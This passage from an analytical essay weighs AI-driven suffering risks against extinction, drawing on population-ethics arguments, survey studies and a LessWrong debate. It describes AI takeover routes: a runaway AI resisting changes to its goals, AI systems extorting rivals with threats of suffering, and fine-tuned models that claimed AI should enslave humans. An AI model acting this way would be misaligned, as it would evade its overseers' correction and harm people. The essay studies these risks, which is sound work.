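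Sittler points out that, in this basic formula, raising Q is not inherently less effective than raising P if the improvement lasts long enough. If 60 trillion people in the vast mixed future were miserable instead of 10 trillion, its total would be about minus 20 trillion, and the total view would rank it last instead of second. Someone who started with *Astronomical Waste* and came to believe this forecast would worry about suffering risk without adopting any new moral premise.

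For that person, concern about suffering extends the case against extinction. They doubt Bostrom's third premise, that future lives would on the whole be happy, but can drop it and keep the rest of the argument. So the image of successive stops describes this route to the concern fairly well, though not a route that starts from the asymmetry or from suffering-focused ethics.

DiGiovanni gives another reason that does not require a settled moral view. Someone unsure which view is correct might choose what is right on a wide range of plausible views. On most views, severe suffering should be prevented, but there is less agreement about what is positively valuable. Others think that uncertainty favours preventing extinction, because survivors could keep thinking about ethics and act on what they learn. DiGiovanni replies that the futures with the most suffering tend to be those that people with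 typical human values no longer control, so survivors could not act on what they learned.

In the table of views, three of the four support concern about suffering risk and only one supports the future-value argument. But this count shows little, because the total view may be more credible than the others, and it implies that far more is at stake in extinction than a person-affecting view does. Someone who gives the total view even modest weight may find that it dominates the comparison.

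### Person-affecting views and both concerns

Gloor has argued that person-affecting views make both concerns important, because existing people have an interest in not dying and suffering risks would be terrible for those who had to live through them. The four futures support his claim for the version with the asymmetry. The version in *Astronomical Waste* supports only the concern about extinction, since on that version the misery of people whose existence depends on present choices gives no reason for action.

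Caviola and colleagues describe one way to justify treating miserable lives differently from happy ones. On this view, being created with a terrible life can make a person worse off than if she had never existed, but being created with a good life cannot make her better off. The difficulty is explaining why existence can be worse for someone than non-existence but not better. Caviola and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Jacob Nebel showing that the position is easier to defend than it first appears.

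In *Population ethics without axiology*, Gloor instead tries to do without an objective ranking of outcomes. He distinguishes a minimal morality of not being a jerk, which forbids violating other people's interests and goals, from the ambition to do the most altruistic thing possible. For people who already exist, both depend on what those people want. For new people, this gives no clear answer, because the number and kinds of interests depend on who is created. That leaves two perspectives, what existing people want from the future and what possible people want from their creators, and Gloor thinks combining them always involves a subjective judgement.

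He compares those who want a vast future to parents who want many children, who may have them but are responsible for taking reasonable precautions so that none will predictably be unhappy. On this account, even someone who longs for the vast happy future has a duty to guard against the mixed one, and this duty doesn't depend on the claim that unborn people lose anything by not existing. But without a single ranking, the account gives no definite answer to how much of a happy future people should give up for a given reduction in risk.

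### What people say about happy and miserable lives

All of these arguments appeal to intuitions about cases. To find out which intuitions people have, Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants recruited online in the United States.

In one experiment, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all, and the average answer was about 76%. Participants who considered how much of a single lifetime would have to be happy gave almost the same answer, 75%.

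Caviola and colleagues then varied how intense the experiences were, with 356 participants. On average, people required 62% to be happy when extreme happiness was weighed against mild unhappiness, and 82% when mild happiness was weighed against extreme unhappiness. With another 278 participants, they stated that the happiness and unhappiness were mild and equally intense. The average was still about 62%, but the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. The high figure for torture and love is therefore probably due partly to the belief that torture is more intense. By any of these averages, the vast mixed future, in which 90% of people are happy, would be worth having.

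To test the asymmetry directly, Caviola and colleagues next asked 157 people to imagine a world with a million inhabitants whose lives were neither good nor bad, and then to add either one extremely happy person or one extremely unhappy one. On a seven-point scale where four meant the world was equally good, the happy addition averaged 5.06 and the unhappy one 3.08. The difference in size between the improvement and the harm was not statistically significant. Another 369 people gave similarly balanced answers when the world began either empty or with ten billion inhabitants. Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, in which only 15% of participants held the strict asymmetry about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought that both the child's possible happiness and its possible suffering were relevant.

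These results favour the fourth premise of the future-value argument. *Astronomical Waste*, however, concerns numbers far larger than one extra person, and people answer differently at that scale. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between two civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times the size of the other, and told them that neither would run short of resources or become overcrowded.

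| Choice of population | Everyone happy | Everyone unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

A score above four means people preferred the larger civilisation, and a score below four the smaller one. Participants wanted more happy people when the numbers were small, but by one billion they slightly preferred the smaller population. Their preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger as the numbers rose. Bostrom's argument assumes that each additional happy life keeps adding value long after the first few billion, which conflicts with these answers. The suffering-risk argument assumes that additional misery keeps mattering, and participants agreed. Some of them mentioned overcrowding in their comments despite the instructions, so worries about space may explain part of the result for happy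 populations.

People also ask for much more happiness when deciding whether to create a world than when judging one. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that Caviola's group also asked people about pushing a button to create a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy inhabitants for each unhappy one, compared with nine in the vast mixed future. In a much smaller pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, all 14 participants refused to press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. When asked how many people would have to receive the pleasure, all but one said that no number would be enough.

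The difference between judging a future and creating it matters for both arguments, because settling space would be an act of creation. A person might agree that a vast future containing both good and bad is better than nothing and still refuse to create it.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers, since people's answers can depend on how the question is put. Caviola and colleagues asked participants to compare a world of 1,000 extremely unhappy people with a world of those same people plus another 1,000 who were slightly less unhappy. Participants tended to prefer the second world because its average happiness was higher, although it contained nearly twice as much misery. But when asked in general terms whether adding unhappy people in this way was good, they said it was bad.

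The Unjournal, which commissions expert evaluations of research, had two specialists assess the study, and David Reinstein summarised their comments. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, suspects that the question's wording produced the three-to-one ratio. The study asked how many people must be happy for a world to be "overall positive". Someone who answers 75% might also require 75% to be unhappy before calling a world negative, and would then be treating happiness and suffering alike. Bruers also had only weak confidence in the finding that people reject the asymmetry, because he expects their answers to change with the populations they are asked about and with further reflection.

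The other, anonymous evaluator objected to presenting an average of conflicting moral positions as what "people believe". The experiment with equally intense experiences illustrates the problem, because its average of 62% is well above the most common answer. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

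## The predictions about AI that each concern needs

Someone can agree that a trillion miserable digital minds would be a disaster and still think it will never happen. In his 2017 talk, Daniel argued that people who take extinction by AI seriously cannot easily dismiss suffering risk as improbable, because worrying about it does not require "any new technology or any qualitatively new feature" beyond what AI risk researchers already consider. He concluded that suffering risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. At the very least, he thought, people who worry about the extinction but not the suffering bear the burden of proof.

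The two technologies Daniel had in mind were artificial sentience, the capacity of a computer system to feel, and superintelligent AI, which could make space settlement possible. Researchers had discussed both by 2017, and Bostrom had used the word "mindcrime" for an AI's mistreatment of conscious minds that it simulates. But artificial sentience has remained a marginal topic in the field. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, covers suffering risks in a short optional note. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) points out that a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks doesn't mention AI suffering.

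A larger difficulty is that researchers can consider a technology without their argument depending on it. Dam inspectors consider both floods and earthquakes, but a collapse that requires both at once is less likely than one that requires only a flood. Whether Daniel is right depends on which predictions must be true for each danger to occur.

### What extinction by AI requires

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break the extinction scenario into steps and insist that evidence for one step does not support the rest. For an AI that acts on its own, the steps come down to four predictions:

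1. Someone builds AI that can plan and act effectively in the world at large.
2. Its goals differ from what people want.
3. People fail to stop it.
4. Its actions kill everyone.

None of these requires the AI to be conscious or hostile. The fourth needs its own argument, because people live all over the world in very different conditions, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat extinction separately from the permanent collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence, since people could survive either.

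Suffering risk does not need the fourth prediction, and some versions do not need the second or third either. This counts in Daniel's favour.

### Suffering as a by-product of an indifferent AI

In the same year, Daniel's institute published a fuller account of the possible causes, Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). One of its arguments starts from the function of pain. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, as when a child touches a hot plate and learns not to do it again. Since evolution produced pain, pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour like this.

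A paperclip-making AI that escaped human control might need workers, such as robots or programs that plan and repair. If workers that felt pain did the job best, and the AI's goal gave no weight to suffering, it would have no reason to avoid building them. It might also run detailed simulations, for instance to estimate whether it will meet aliens who could disrupt production. If the simulated creatures were conscious, they could suffer as animals have throughout evolution.

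Sotala and Gloor suggest that such workers might have negative emotions and hardly any positive ones. They draw on a theory by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, in which negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape. Positive emotions such as joy prompt play and exploration, through which an individual builds up skills, friendships and possessions. An AI that ran a centrally planned economy would gain from workers that respond correctly to danger, but might gain little from workers that accumulate resources of their own. This argument extends a theory about human emotions to machines that nobody has built, and Sotala and Gloor present its conclusion only as a possibility.

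This route relies on the first three predictions of the extinction argument, but it does not depend on whether anyone dies. The AI might leave some people alive, or it might kill everyone and keep operating. 80,000 Hours notes in a footnote that a suffering risk could arise in the second way, after human extinction.

Concern about suffering caused by an indifferent AI also needs the prediction that its efficient workers or useful simulations would suffer. Sotala and Gloor call the requirements for suffering a major question mark. An indifferent AI would probably create a great many suffering programs if very simple ones can suffer, and fewer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model. Sotala and Gloor also mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea that minds could function with differing degrees of bliss and no suffering. DiGiovanni thinks that if such minds are very easy to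 design, this kind of suffering risk is unlikely by default.

Two variants involve an AI that follows its designers' instructions. Designers might build an AI that cares only about humans, which would then ignore the suffering of everything else. Or they might build one that aims for the greatest total happiness. If it followed the reasoning in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* about the losses caused by delay, it might use suffering workers rather than take the time to design better ones.

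### Digital minds neglected by people who remain in control

Fernandez and colleagues consider four possible futures, based on whether advanced AI systems are conscious and whether society believes they are. They judge the worst to be the one in which AI systems are conscious but society thinks they are not. The second worst is the one in which society wrongly believes AI systems are conscious, because people might give up resources and power for the sake of machines that feel nothing. These rankings are qualitative and are not probabilities, and they cover political instability and human disempowerment as well as AI suffering.

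The customer-service program from the beginning of this report belongs to the worst of these futures. Daniel worried in particular about a first generation of "voiceless" digital minds that could not tell anyone about their distress. Even people who suspected it might not act. Bostrom points out that nobody knows whether happy minds will be the most productive, since anxious ones might work harder. If they did, a company that treated its digital workers kindly would lose business to one that did not. Sotala and Gloor compare this to military spending. Nearly everyone would be better off if all countries halved their armies and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has an incentive to go first.

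The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful, expecting that computer copies of human brains would work most of the time but be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that this relies on economic pressure happening to favor well-being. Ben West is also hopeful. He argues that people who cause suffering are mostly lazy rather than evil, so a cheaper alternative can end a cruel practice, as meat grown from cells might end factory farming. On either view, much depends on whether the cheapest option also causes little suffering.

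Forecasts about who will make digital minds give some support to this route. *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey by Caviola and Saad, asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median participant then expected companies to produce 65% of the digital minds in existence ten years later, and only 37% of these minds to have been created intentionally. Participants were sharply divided on intent, with one large group expecting almost none to be intentional and another expecting nearly all to be. Participants also broadly expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds can be harmed or benefited.

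Neglect does not require people to lose control or anyone to die. Early extinction would prevent it, since nobody would be left to build digital minds. Participants mentioned an earlier catastrophe far more often than any other obstacle to digital minds. A person who becomes more worried about imminent extinction should therefore become slightly less worried about neglect.

### Conflict between powerful agents

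If two powerful agents want the same resources and only one of them cares about suffering, the other could gain an advantage by threatening to create it. Sotala and Gloor describe this as extortion. They add that it complicates the otherwise sensible precaution of giving an AI the fallback goal of reducing suffering in case its main goal fails, because a rival would then know that it could use suffering as a threat.

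Carrying out a threat usually leaves both sides worse off, so each has a reason to settle. DiGiovanni answers that the same is true of wars between people, which still happen, and that the reasons, which political scientists have studied at length, would apply to AIs too.

Conflict requires several powerful agents, whereas the paperclip scenario requires only one runaway AI. Conflict could happen without people losing control or anyone dying out, because the agents could be AIs that faithfully serve rival governments, and everyone could survive.

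Conflict remains a large part of the work of the Center on Long-Term Risk, the successor to Daniel's institute. In April 2026 it published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. These are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. Suppose that two AIs are bargaining over 100 units of resources, that each has committed to demanding 60, and that a fight would leave each with 10. If they had agreed beforehand to split the resources equally whenever their demands clashed, each would get 50. If their demands were compatible, the agreement would change nothing. The center's *Research* page lists three obstacles, one of which is that making conflict less damaging gives each side an incentive to demand more.

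### Suffering that someone or something intends

Daniel thought that evil intent accounted for only a tiny part of the danger, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, from 2026, describes the organisation as mainly concerned with scenarios in which an agent creates suffering deliberately. In its yearly review, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) still described its research as primarily about conflict and cooperation between AI systems. It now also studies spite, sadism and a taste for punishment outside any conflict, and by July 2026 it had decided to narrow its experimental work to malevolent "personas". A persona is a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in the text a language model learns from, so training that brings out one can bring out the others.

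There is experimental evidence for that last step. Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice, at rates as high as 50%. Anders Cairns Woodruff trained a model only on expressions of unpopular taste in music and architecture, and it gave misaligned answers to about 16% of the same test questions. These experiments make it more plausible that harmful traits could appear without anybody choosing them. They do not show that a model would have a lasting preference for suffering, or the power to act on one.

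The change of emphasis does not necessarily mean that the organisation considers malevolent AI likely, because it also gives practical reasons for studying personas, including that they can be studied now. Its researchers argue in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that preventing malicious personas would probably reduce both existential risk and suffering risk.

A malevolent person could also cause a suffering risk by using an obedient AI, without humans losing control of it. DiGiovanni gives this as one reason why solving alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing suffering risks. Another is the near miss, in which an AI's goals are close to human values but wrong in a dangerous way.

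| Route | Must humans lose control? | Possible if nobody dies out? | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent AI | Usually | Yes, and also after extinction | Efficient workers or useful simulations suffer |
| Neglect | No | Yes, and early extinction would prevent it | People create suffering minds and fail to notice or care |
| Conflict | No | Yes | Several powerful agents make threats and carry some out |
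| Intended suffering | Only if an AI acts on its own | Yes | A powerful agent aims at suffering |

### Whether digital minds can suffer

All four routes lead to vast suffering mainly through digital minds, so they share a prediction that extinction by AI does not require, which is that digital minds will be able to suffer. This prediction rests on the philosophical claim that a mind can be conscious whatever it is made of. Some philosophers and scientists think instead that only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness depends on processes such as metabolism. If they are right, a paperclip AI could still kill everyone, but its digital workers would not feel anything.

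The 67 participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* mostly favoured the first position. Their median estimate was 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create one. Their median probability of this happening was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Many reasoned that what matters about the brain is how it functions, and that a computer could function the same way. Some cited a thought experiment in which engineers replace a brain's parts one by one with artificial equivalents, and it seems implausible that experience would vanish partway through. Sceptics doubted that any computation is enough for experience.

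Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. A larger survey asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public about the chance of AI with subjective experience. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports that their median estimates for 2034 were 25% to 30%. Both groups reached 50% at 2050, the same year as Caviola and Saad's participants. This agreement is some reassurance about the sample, but weaker evidence that the estimates are correct, since building AI systems does not make someone an expert on consciousness.

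A third survey looks less favourable. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked respondents which groups include some conscious members. Of those who answered, only 6% chose current AI systems and 39% chose future ones. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so they cannot be compared directly with a median of 73%. The question also had no option for people who were unsure, so someone who thought conscious AI 45% likely might reasonably not have chosen it.

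A mind could also have experiences without being able to suffer, for example if it saw colours but felt neither pleasure nor pain. Caviola and Saad partly dealt with this by asking only about digital minds that could be harmed or benefited at least roughly as much as a typical human. They asked participants to predict the overall welfare of such minds ten years after the first one, on a scale from one (strongly negative) to seven (strongly positive). The median answer was five and the mean 4.4. Twenty percent expected a negative balance, citing neglect of welfare in design, mistreatment and suffering during training. The more hopeful participants expected people to design minds for well-being, or the minds to modify themselves.

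Someone certain that computers cannot feel would still have some reason to worry about suffering risks. DiGiovanni includes the possibility that people spread wildlife to other planets, where animals would face the same hunger, disease and predators as on Earth. But this would require an unusual motive for settling space, and it has little to do with the AI risks that Daniel wanted to compare.

### How many there would be, and for how long

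Suffering on a cosmic scale also requires an enormous number of beings that can suffer. Participants estimated how long after the first digital mind it would take for digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity (the capacity to be harmed or benefited) of various numbers of people.

| Humans matched | Median estimate | Mean, leaving out those who answered "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
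| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

The means are much higher because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or millennia. Those who expected fast growth pointed out that a company able to run one digital mind could cheaply copy it. If a mind needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, in line with some estimates for the human brain, a trillion minds would need about 10²⁷, and one participant thought this much effective computing power might exist by then.

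These estimates also assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040. The median participant put the chance of any digital mind by then at only 40%. One participant noted that this assumption leads to faster forecasts, because if digital minds appear that soon, they are presumably easy to make.

If a trillion minds each suffered for one year, the total would equal everyone alive today suffering continuously for 125 years. Suffering on Earth alone could therefore become very large, and might meet the older definition of suffering risk. Meeting the newer definition, which measures suffering against expected future suffering, probably requires settling space.

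On the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Tobias Baumann on Space Colonization and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann, co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, was not very confident either way about whether people would settle space on a large scale. He asked what the motive would be, since Mars is barren and a bunker in Antarctica would be a better refuge. He focused on space settlement because it could multiply the size of civilisation by a million or a billion. Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ future lives relies on the same prediction, so doubts about space settlement also weaken the future-value argument, but they don't affect the present-people argument.

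The suffering must also go on long enough. Extinction is permanent, but suffering stops unless something keeps it going. Daniel gave a toy example of an AI that automatically shuts down after 1,000 years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, since the AI would have plenty of time to kill everyone, but it would prevent a suffering risk that lasts longer.

DiGiovanni explains that an AI could keep a bad state going because an agent judges its plans by its current goals, and so has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. If one AI defeated its rivals and could keep people from interfering, its goals might shape the future indefinitely. This applies to an indifferent or malevolent AI, but less well to neglect, because people who remain in control can change their minds. Participants in the survey thought that moderate public support for basic protections might emerge within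 ten years of the first digital mind. DiGiovanni replies that if people settled space before they had thought the matter through, the distances between settlements would make a common reform very hard.

### Where the burden of proof falls

Daniel's inference has a gap because each extra prediction lowers the probability of the outcome. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that people lose control of AI and, if they do, a 50% chance that everyone dies. Her estimate for extinction by AI is then 5%. She also thinks it 50% likely that digital minds can suffer, 20% likely that an AI out of control would create vast numbers of them if they can suffer, and 50% likely that this would last. Her estimate for suffering caused by an AI out of control is 10% × 50% × 20% × 50%, or 0.5%. She can consistently worry ten times as much about extinction as about this suffering, and she has met Daniel's burden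 by stating what she doubts.

But Ana has left out the 90% of cases in which people keep control. If digital minds can suffer in half of these, and in one in twenty of those society creates vast numbers of them and neglects them for long enough, that adds 90% × 50% × 5%, or 2.25%. Her total for suffering risk becomes 2.75%, a little over half of her estimate for extinction, which arguably fits Daniel's "not much more unlikely".

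These numbers are all invented, but they show what his conclusion depends on. Most of Ana's suffering risk comes from futures without the kind of failure that people who fear extinction expect. Someone who thinks runaway AI is science fiction could drop the 10% and still have reason to worry about neglect. So accepting the predictions behind concern about extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish suffering risk.

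### Published judgements of likelihood

Four published judgements differ widely.

| Source | Outcome judged | Compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel, 2017 | Severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far | Not much less likely than extinction by AI |
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | The same, in nearly the same words | Comparable probability |
| DiGiovanni, 2023 | The worst suffering risks | Much less likely |
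| 80,000 Hours, undated | Outcomes worse than human extinction | Much less likely, and very unlikely overall |

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different outcomes. 80,000 Hours says the likelihood of suffering risks depends largely on how they are defined. It thinks some future suffering is very likely, and that there could be vastly more than Earth has seen, simply because there may be many more individuals. By that standard, its view could be even less reassuring than Daniel's. Its low estimate covers only futures worse than no future at all.

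Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of suffering outcome, which set very different standards. In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they outnumber happy ones over all of time. Suppose a future contains ten trillion people, of whom 1% are miserable and the rest are happy. A hundred billion miserable lives might well qualify as astronomical suffering, but the future is nowhere near net suffering. It is far better than extinction if one miserable life cancels one happy life, but slightly worse if it cancels a hundred. Two people with the same forecast can therefore disagree about the probability of an outcome worse than extinction because they weigh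 miserable lives against happy ones differently.

The comparison also varies, since Daniel compared suffering risks with extinction caused by AI, while DiGiovanni and 80,000 Hours compared them with human extinction in general. They also stress different evidence. Daniel warned that people underestimate unprecedented events because they cannot recall an example. That is a fair reason to raise a low estimate, but human extinction is unprecedented too, so the warning does little to close the gap between the two estimates. 80,000 Hours mentions that agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, which might keep suffering risks low, but adds that this is hard to know because the field is so neglected. None of the four derives its judgement from a calculation. DiGiovanni's more cautious view comes from the same organisation as Daniel's, six years later, so the difference is not simply between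 advocates and outsiders.

### Whether many unlikely routes add up

Each route to astronomical suffering may be improbable, but there are several, and only one has to happen. Sotala and Gloor rely partly on this when they argue for "several plausible routes". The Center on Long-Term Risk's persona agenda likewise says that no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely, and gives this as a reason to choose research useful in many scenarios.

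Several unlikely routes can add up to a larger risk. Ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance, give a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, that at least one occurs. But suppose all ten require the same condition, which has a 2% chance of being true, and each has an even chance of occurring if it is. Each route still has a 1% chance, but the chance that at least one occurs cannot exceed 2%. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that estimates of overall extinction risk must account for both alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities.

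The routes to suffering do all require that digital minds can suffer. This limits their combined probability very little for someone who accepts the survey's median estimate of a 73% chance that digital minds will be created. But if someone thinks conscious computers are 1% likely, the combined probability of the routes through digital minds cannot exceed 1%, however many there are.

The number of routes to large-scale suffering also does not by itself bring its probability closer to that of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki list several routes to extinction too, including misuse, unsafe organisations and competition between developers. And splitting one route into several makes the list longer without increasing the danger. For example, "an indifferent AI runs simulations" can be divided into simulations of aliens, of economies and of evolution, but the three together are no more likely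 than the original.

Sotala and Gloor also appeal to what they call the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. A good outcome needs many things to go right, and a single failure can spoil it. If a flourishing future needs ten independent conditions, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten hold is only 35%. The remaining 65% includes every kind of disappointment, from extinction to a dull but painless world, so astronomical suffering would make up most of it only if failures tended to lead there. Sotala and Gloor give some reasons to think that failures tend towards suffering, such as evidence that bad experiences affect people more strongly than good ones. They also report an opposing argument from Carl Shulman. If some civilisations use their resources to produce as much pleasure as possible, and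 pleasure takes no more resources to produce than pain, then even a slight preference for pleasure over pain could lead to far more happiness than suffering.

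## Large stakes and small probabilities in each argument

A person who thinks cosmic suffering is much less likely than extinction may still prioritise it, because an unlikely disaster can matter more than a likelier one if it is bad enough. The future-value argument also relies on large stakes to make up for a small probability. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert summarise a calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in which lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves far more lives in expectation than handing out bed nets against malaria. With a hundred trillion future people at stake, that reduction saves a million lives in expectation.

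If a future full of suffering would be a thousand times worse than losing those hundred trillion lives, the same multiplication makes preventing it the higher priority, unless it is also a thousand times less likely or harder to prevent. If both arguments rest on this kind of calculation, concern about suffering risks does seem to extend the case against extinction, with higher stakes and a lower probability.

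### A million times worse

In 2017, readers of the online forum LessWrong discussed the text of Daniel's talk on suffering risks. One of them, posting as cousin_it, wrote that a suffering outcome could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely. Cousin_it concluded that, if so, focusing on suffering risks was correct, and asked for counterarguments. Cousin_it still thought suffering risks were much less likely than extinction, but no longer saw this as a reason to ignore them.

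Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that anyone who accepted the figure of a million should worry mainly about suffering, but he didn't accept it. He guessed that suffering risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction, and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective.

These guesses imply a threshold. If a suffering outcome is *k* times as bad as extinction, then

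value of work on suffering risk ÷ value of work on extinction = *k* × 1/100 × 1/10 = *k*/1,000

Suppose extinction has a 10% chance, and some amount of effort removes a hundredth of that risk, or 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that the suffering outcome has a 0.1% chance, and the same effort removes a thousandth of that risk, or 0.0001 percentage points. The first reduction is 1,000 times larger, so suffering risk takes priority only if *k* is above 1,000. If *k* is a million, work on suffering risk does 1,000 times as much good as work on extinction. If *k* is 100, it does a tenth as much.

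Christiano didn't calculate either of his numbers, and the threshold depends on both. His factor of 10 covers only direct interventions, such as making civilisation less vulnerable to extortion. He thought research into suffering risks and new ways to reduce them was much more attractive than any direct intervention. If such research closed the gap in effectiveness, the threshold would drop to 100. If suffering risk were also half as likely as extinction, which is closer to Daniel's estimate, it would drop to two.

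Much therefore depends on where the million comes from. Cousin_it pictured the possible futures as a flat plain, where an AI simply kills everyone, with a tall peak where things go well and a far deeper pit around it. Preventing extinction is worth the height of the peak. The suffering argument's million holds only if the pit is a million times as deep as the peak is high. The number of people can't explain that difference, since space has room for as many happy minds as miserable ones. Cousin_it argued that the pit is deeper because pain is easy to produce, whereas a life that fulfils human values needs many things at once.

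Christiano pointed to a 2012 post by Carl Shulman that challenges this. As Knutsson summarises it in a reply, Shulman argues that a given amount of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. Human bodies make agony easier to cause than ecstasy, but engineers designing new minds need not keep that feature. Christiano gave a more than 25% chance that good experiences could be as efficient as bad ones.

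### Why an average of ratios misleads

If there is a 75% chance that suffering is a million times as weighty and a 25% chance that it is equally weighty, the average weight is about 750,000, so the 25% chance may seem too small to matter. Christiano objected that this is the wrong average, for a reason that is easier to see with smaller numbers.

Suppose an empty universe scores 0 and a suffering outcome scores −100. Suppose also that two possibilities are equally likely. Either happiness is always much weaker than pain, so the best possible future scores 1, or happiness can be as intense as pain, so the best possible future scores 100.

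| | Chance | Gain from preventing extinction | Gain from preventing the suffering outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness is feeble | 50% | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Happiness can match pain | 50% | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Average | | 50.5 | 100 | 50.5 |

Someone choosing between the two would gain 100 on average from preventing the suffering outcome and 50.5 from preventing extinction, a ratio of about two. The average of the ratios is also 50.5, which would suggest that preventing the suffering outcome is about 50 times as valuable. That figure is misleading because it weights the two rows equally, although far more is at stake for extinction in the second.

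In the thread's numbers, the ratio is a million to one with 75% probability and one to one with 25%. The ratio of expected gains is then about four, far below Christiano's threshold of 1,000. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that happiness can match pain would bring the ratio down to that threshold. Someone who relied on a chance that small would be letting an improbable but enormous stake decide the question, which Christiano warned against. His own 25% is large enough to avoid that problem.

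How intense happiness can be is a factual question, so in principle there is a single scale for adding things up, but the scale itself is in dispute when we ask the moral question of how much suffering should count against equally intense happiness. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that one unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness and that it cancels 100. If she measures everything in units of happiness, suffering counts for 1 or 100, and on average for 50.5. If she measures everything in units of suffering, happiness counts for 1 or 0.01, and on average for 0.505, so suffering counts for about twice as much as happiness. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, and they don't settle whether the second view gives more weight to suffering than the first does, or less weight to happiness.

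Philosophers call this a two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle about two sealed envelopes, one holding twice as much money as the other. If yours holds $10, the other seems equally likely to hold $5 or $20, an average of $12.50. Swapping therefore seems better, but the same reasoning then favors swapping back. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, raised the moral version as a warning against averaging across ethical theories. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, a reply from people who estimate how much different animals' welfare counts, accepts that some, but not all, averaging of this kind is inappropriate. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* proposes using one's own experience as the fixed unit and treating everything else as uncertain relative to it. This could work for comparing a chicken with a human, because people have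 direct access only to human experience. It helps less with the exchange rate between suffering and happiness, since people experience both firsthand and still disagree about the rate.

A person could still insist on a common scale. The best-known rule is to multiply the score each theory gives an option by one's confidence in that theory, then add up the results. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) examines this rule using the example of a trivial social lie. Telling the truth scores 10 and lying −100 under Kant's ethics, while they score 1 and 2 under utilitarianism. Someone who is one-third confident in Kant and two-thirds in utilitarianism gets 4 for the truth and −32 for the lie, so by this rule she should tell the truth even though she thinks lying is probably right. By the same method, 1% confidence that suffering counts a million times as much as happiness adds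 about 10,000 to its weight, ten times Christiano's threshold.

But the method doesn't only favour theories focused on suffering. Cotra worries that giving the long-term outlook a 1% chance of being right would mean having to fund nothing else. Here the same effect favours preventing extinction. The theory that puts the highest numbers on the common scale wins. Baker considers rescaling the theories so that none can dominate, but the method then ignores real differences in how much is at stake under each theory. He concludes that the method is much less plausible than its rivals.

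So hedging between moral views can't produce the million without an arbitrary choice of units, but firmly holding a strongly suffering-focused view can. Gloor, who joined the discussion, said he was confident in putting suffering risks first only given values on which reducing suffering matters much more than promoting happiness. The case against extinction doesn't contain that moral premise, and a person who holds it doesn't need a tiny probability to conclude that suffering risks come first.

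### Fanaticism

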